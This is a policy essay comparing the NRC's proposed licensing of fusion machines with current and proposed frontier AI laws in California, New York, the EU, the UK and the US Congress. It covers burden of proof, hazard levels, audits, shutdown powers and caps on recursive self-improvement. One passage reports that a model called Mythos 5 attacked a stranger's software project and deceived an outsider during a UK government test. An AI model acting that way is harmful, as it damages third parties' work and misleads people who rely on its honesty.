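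The agency's staff had considered three approaches: treating fusion machines like fission reactors under Part 53, licensing them by the radioactive material they use and make, or starting with the material and later deciding which machines needed reactor rules. The commissioners chose to license by material, a framework US regulators already use for everything from portable gauges to large industrial irradiators. The definition of "fusion machine" describes only the machine's role, which is to transform atomic nuclei by fusion and capture the products, and leaves fusion undefined.

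An applicant would have to submit:

- a general description of the machine
- a summary of its operating and emergency procedures for radiation safety
- a description of who is responsible for radiation safety
- a description of its training programme
- a description of its inspection and maintenance programmes
- its method for keeping an inventory of radioactive material.

The summary of procedures has to cover shielding, interlocks, access controls and radiation monitors. If part of a machine doesn't fit the standard questions, the applicant can describe what is different and explain why it is safe, but would also have to supply any other information the NRC asked for in talks before the application. Most applicants would also have to submit an environmental report, and some would have to show how they would pay to dismantle the machine.

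A "general description" is much less detailed than the essentially complete plant design that the NRC requires to certify a standard reactor. But the applicant also has to state which radioactive substances the machine will use and make, and how much of each. That depends on the design, because neutrons from the fusion reactions make the surrounding structure radioactive, and the substances they produce vary with the metal the engineers choose. The agency says it doesn't yet have enough information to list these substances for the whole industry, and it plans to decide case by case which ones need extra security.

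An applicant can do much of what the emergency rules require with a few facts about its machine. According to the NRC, companies expect to hold 5 to 10 million curies of tritium, the radioactive form of hydrogen, which is roughly 500 to 1,000 grams. An applicant that holds more than a set quantity must either show that no release could give a person offsite more than 1 rem or write an emergency plan. Suppose a company has 800 grams on site and calculates that each gram released would give someone at the fence 0.02 rem (an invented figure). A release of 50 grams, one sixteenth of the stock, would then reach the limit. To avoid writing the plan, the company has to show that no accident could release more than that, perhaps because it stores the tritium in separate containers. The company needs to know where its tritium is to make this argument, but the regulator can check the argument without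 judging the reactor design.

The proposal also rests on assumptions about every machine it covers. The NRC calls these machines "near-term", which describes their characteristics and not a date:

- They contain no material that could sustain a fission chain reaction.
- Fusion stops without anyone intervening if something goes wrong.
- The structure needs no active cooling after shutdown to keep the radioactive material inside.
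- Credible accidents would give people only low doses, such as less than 1 rem offsite.
- The machine needs active equipment, such as heating and fuel injection, to keep fusion going.

The agency states that the rule is not meant for speculative machines that differ greatly from the known designs. The commissioners want staff to tell them about any planned design with much greater hazards. The rule names no design, but it depends on features that all the known designs share, and physicists could establish those features long before any of the designs produced commercial power. Nobody can list such shared features for AGI. In particular, nobody can promise that an AGI will stop by itself when something goes wrong.

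Public comments on the fusion proposal closed on 27 May 2026. The next formal step is a final rule, which Congress has required by 31 December 2027. Fusion machines are still regulated in the meantime, because states that license radioactive material under agreements with the NRC have overseen laboratory-scale fusion devices for more than 25 years.

The NRC can tolerate these gaps because it can demand more information, add conditions to a licence, and withhold the licence until it is satisfied, so an unexpected design delays the applicant rather than endangering the public. AI regulators mostly lack this power.

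### What AI laws require now

The main AI laws regulate the process developers follow. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers whose models exceed a computation threshold, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, publish a report with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using models internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

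The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After negotiations with the governor, the state replaced most of that version with weaker duties, close to California's. Illinois has since passed a similar law, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A code of practice, finished in July 2025, gives them a way to show they comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements. A company that signs must define its own levels of risk, decide in advance which are acceptable, and give the EU's AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market. If the company finds the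 risk unacceptable by its own criteria, it must not go ahead with the model.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Main documents | Published framework, and a report with each new model | Published framework | Framework and model reports, given to the AI Office |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
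| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The fines differ more than the duties do. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, a fine of 3% would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

### Laws that rest on the company's own rules

All three laws rely on documents that developers write themselves. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as trusting companies to design suitable practices, because they hold much of the expertise, and giving government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that these frameworks matter more now that legislation uses them as a point of reference. It assesses each company's framework against 65 weighted criteria taken partly from nuclear power, aviation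 and finance.

Unlike a voluntary framework, SB 53 allows a large developer to be fined for breaking its own published rules or making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. But the company can still change the rules, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 therefore allows the kind of change Anthropic made in February, when it dropped its promise to pause. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a cautious company that makes more promises has more ways to violate the law than a careless one. A minimum standard would fix this, but someone in government would have to know enough to write it.

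The definition of an incident is also narrow. California's law mostly covers events that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and cases where a model deceives its own developer outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. When Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project during a UK government test, nobody was injured, and the model deceived an outsider rather than its developer. An event like that might well fall outside the definition, even though an aviation regulator would want to hear about a near miss of this kind.

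The public can't yet learn much about what regulators have received. SB 53 exempts companies' incident reports from California's public records law, and the state's emergency office doesn't have to publish its first anonymised summary until 1 January 2027. New York's act takes effect on the same day. In Europe, the AI Office has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August. The laws are too new to have much of an enforcement record, so nobody can yet judge whether regulators check companies' claims in practice as much as they trust them.

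### The proposals of 2026

Many people want regulation before AGI's design is known. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. In the letter, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they ask for government-set standards and mandatory independent audits. They cite whistleblower reports and incidents that summer involving several AI agents.

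California's government published its own recommendations on 18 November. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would need a verified way to shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office defines as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. Two recently signed laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, already set up a framework for independent verifiers and a register of AI auditors, who would do some of the checking.

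On the same day, the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which points out that Britain has no law on frontier AI safety. The UK AI Security Institute tests models only with companies' permission, and it can't insist on access before release or act when its assessment differs from a company's. The committee lists ten gaps, including no definition of acceptable risk, no safety evidence before release, and no power to halt deployment. It thinks Britain may need five approaches at once: targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention.

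Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill's duties vary with the developer's size and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. The bill's uniform national standards are meant to prevent a patchwork of state rules. Senators have discussed letting the commerce secretary request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), which cites a Senate aide and a lobbyist. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that more plans are coming from Democrats preparing for the new Congress.

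The proposal closest to ordinary safety engineering is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short, unsigned US policy paper. Federal agencies and national laboratories would publish a common scale of AI hazard levels within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to models and facilities, and review each model's safeguards during development. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks in AI for high-risk military and intelligence work could face civil liability.

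### Whether hazard levels would carry over

The paper takes its scale from two existing systems. The US Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities into hazard categories, starting mainly from the amount of radioactive material they contain. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention describes four biosafety levels for laboratories, from ordinary benches for harmless microbes to sealed rooms and full-body suits for viruses such as Ebola.

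Both systems work without a reference design for the building, which makes them appealing models for AI regulation. An inspector can categorize a facility from its inventory, and a laboratory can choose its precautions from the name of the virus and the work it plans to do. Physicists can weigh plutonium, and doctors learned how dangerous Ebola is from outbreaks, but an AI hazard level would have to come from tests of what a model can do, so it would have all the problems of capability thresholds. Having the government set the levels instead of the company would remove one conflict of interest but wouldn't make the measurements any better.

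Biologists handle samples they can't identify with extra caution until they know more. A safety scale for AI could work the same way, with each new model starting at a high level and moving down as evidence of its safety came in. If every model started at the lowest level, companies would have a reason not to look very hard for dangers.

### Who has to prove what

These laws and proposals differ most in what happens when nobody knows whether a system is safe. Suppose the limit on acceptable risk is 1 in 100,000, and the best available evidence shows only that the risk is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1,000. This evidence cannot prove that the risk is below the limit or above it, so the system stays off the market if the burden of proof is on the developer and goes on sale if it is on the regulator. Evidence about a technology with no reference design will often be this vague, so the burden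 of proof may matter more than the exact limit.

| Rule or proposal | Who must show something | What they must show | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 53 | Applicant | The design meets the safety criteria | NRC, before operation |
| Fusion proposal | Applicant | It can handle its radioactive material safely | NRC or a state, before it gets a licence |
| SB 53 | Developer | It has published a framework and follows it | The public and the state |
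| EU code | Developer | The risk is acceptable by the developer's own criteria | AI Office, before sale |
| California's proposals | Developer | It meets state standards | Independent verifiers, at every stage |
| UK committee | Developer | The model is safe enough to release | Government bodies, before release |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Developer | It manages catastrophic risk and reports incidents | Independent auditors and the federal government |
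| Senate plan | Developer, when asked | It is taking reasonable steps | Commerce secretary |
| Hazard levels | Developer | Its safeguards match the model's level | Federal examiners inside the company |

The AI rules differ from the nuclear ones more than the table shows. A nuclear applicant can't operate without a licence, whereas a developer under SB 53 can release its model without anyone's permission, and the state's attorney general has to prove a violation afterwards. To use an emergency shutdown power, the state also has to notice the danger and be sure enough of it to act. The UK committee's call for safety evidence before release comes closest to a licence.

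A licence would be no use if no developer could ever earn one. The strongest safety arguments published so far for frontier models have serious, acknowledged gaps, so a regulator that demanded the standard of proof used in the nuclear industry would in effect ban these models. Some people want such a ban, but others could reasonably prefer a licence for specific dangerous activities, such as connecting a model to a power grid, where a developer can say what might go wrong.

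### The case against the new proposals

Ziosi and colleagues accept that more regulation should follow SB 53, but the evidence dilemma they describe is also a reason for patience. If California had fixed its standards in 2024, it might have required tests that every model now passes. The state can reduce this risk by putting the duty in the statute and leaving the tests to an agency that can update them. The NRC's fusion proposal similarly puts short requirements in the rule and most of the detail in separate guidance.

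In practice, there may be no one able to do the checking. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods auditors use to evaluate them. METR needed about eleven weeks of access for its autumn study of Anthropic. If a company trained a new frontier model every thirteen weeks, an audit of that length would end only two weeks before the next model arrived. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) adds that lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do and what the pitfalls are. If audits become compulsory before there are enough good auditors, companies will probably hire whoever is available, and a clean report from a weak auditor may be worse than none. Examiners who work inside the company all year would at least not have to start each audit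 from scratch.

The cap on recursive self-improvement is hard to define. If it covers only a model that designs its successor "without human input", a company can get around it by having one employee approve each design. A cap on the pace of automated research would be harder to evade, but METR's estimates of Anthropic's speed-up were too uncertain for a court to enforce one. A cap on something countable, such as how much computing power a company lets AI systems use for research without a person's approval, would be cruder but easier to enforce.

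Whether Congress or the states should act is also disputed. Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid* that Congress, not the states, must take decisive action because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. A company can't easily train one model to fifty sets of standards, and a state can't negotiate with China. The coalition that wrote to the Senate replies that Congress should set a strong minimum and let states go further, and it warns against trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones. The coalition's position seems safer for now, because a weak federal law that replaced the state rules would remove the only binding duties in the United States, and states can try different rules while nobody knows which ones work. Arnold and Amdur's argument is stronger for powers such as a cap on research, which a company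 might escape by moving the work to another state.

This problem is harder for Britain. Its MPs note that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law, and that an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, is difficult to control after release. A power to halt deployment would let Britain stop a company from selling a model to British hospitals, but it wouldn't retrieve the copies already on people's computers. The committee therefore asks for stronger safeguards before any irreversible release.

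### The two systems under these laws

System A, the larger successor to today's models, falls under nearly all of these laws. Its training exceeds every computation threshold, and its developer is rich enough to owe the full set of duties. The company would publish a framework and a report in California, give a longer report to the EU's AI Office, and perhaps have federal examiners on site. Because the weights stay fixed after release, these documents would describe the system that customers use. Nobody could block its release under SB 53, and under the EU code the company would first apply criteria that it wrote itself.

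System B, with its new architecture, might fall outside most of these rules. It needs too little computation to count as a frontier model in California, so the state would not require a framework or incident reports from its developer. The FRONTIER Act's duties vary with the developer's size, and System B's developer might be a small firm. The EU partly addresses this, because the European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk based on its abilities even if it falls below the computation threshold, but someone would first have to bring the model to the Commission's attention. California's proposed baseline standards for all AI companies would also apply to the firm if legislators adopt them and the firm does business in the state.

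SB 53 requires a new report when a developer releases a substantially modified version of a model, but System B keeps learning and changes a little every day, so it has no new version to release. A law could instead require a report whenever the system's test results change by more than a set amount, or every month regardless. The fusion proposal offers a closer parallel. It requires applicants to keep a running inventory of radioactive material, because the machine makes more of it as it operates. A similar rule could require System B's developer to keep a current record of what each copy has learned to do.

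Regulators could also set rules for the customer. Health regulators already oversee hospitals and can require evidence about any system that doses patients, regardless of who built it or how little computation went into it. A hospital would then need either a proof like the one for the drug pump or extensive testing before it could switch on System B. This approach would not cover harmful uses by people who don't seek permission. But it would require a licence for some of the most dangerous legitimate uses, and inspectors can find a hospital much more easily than a small firm's computers.
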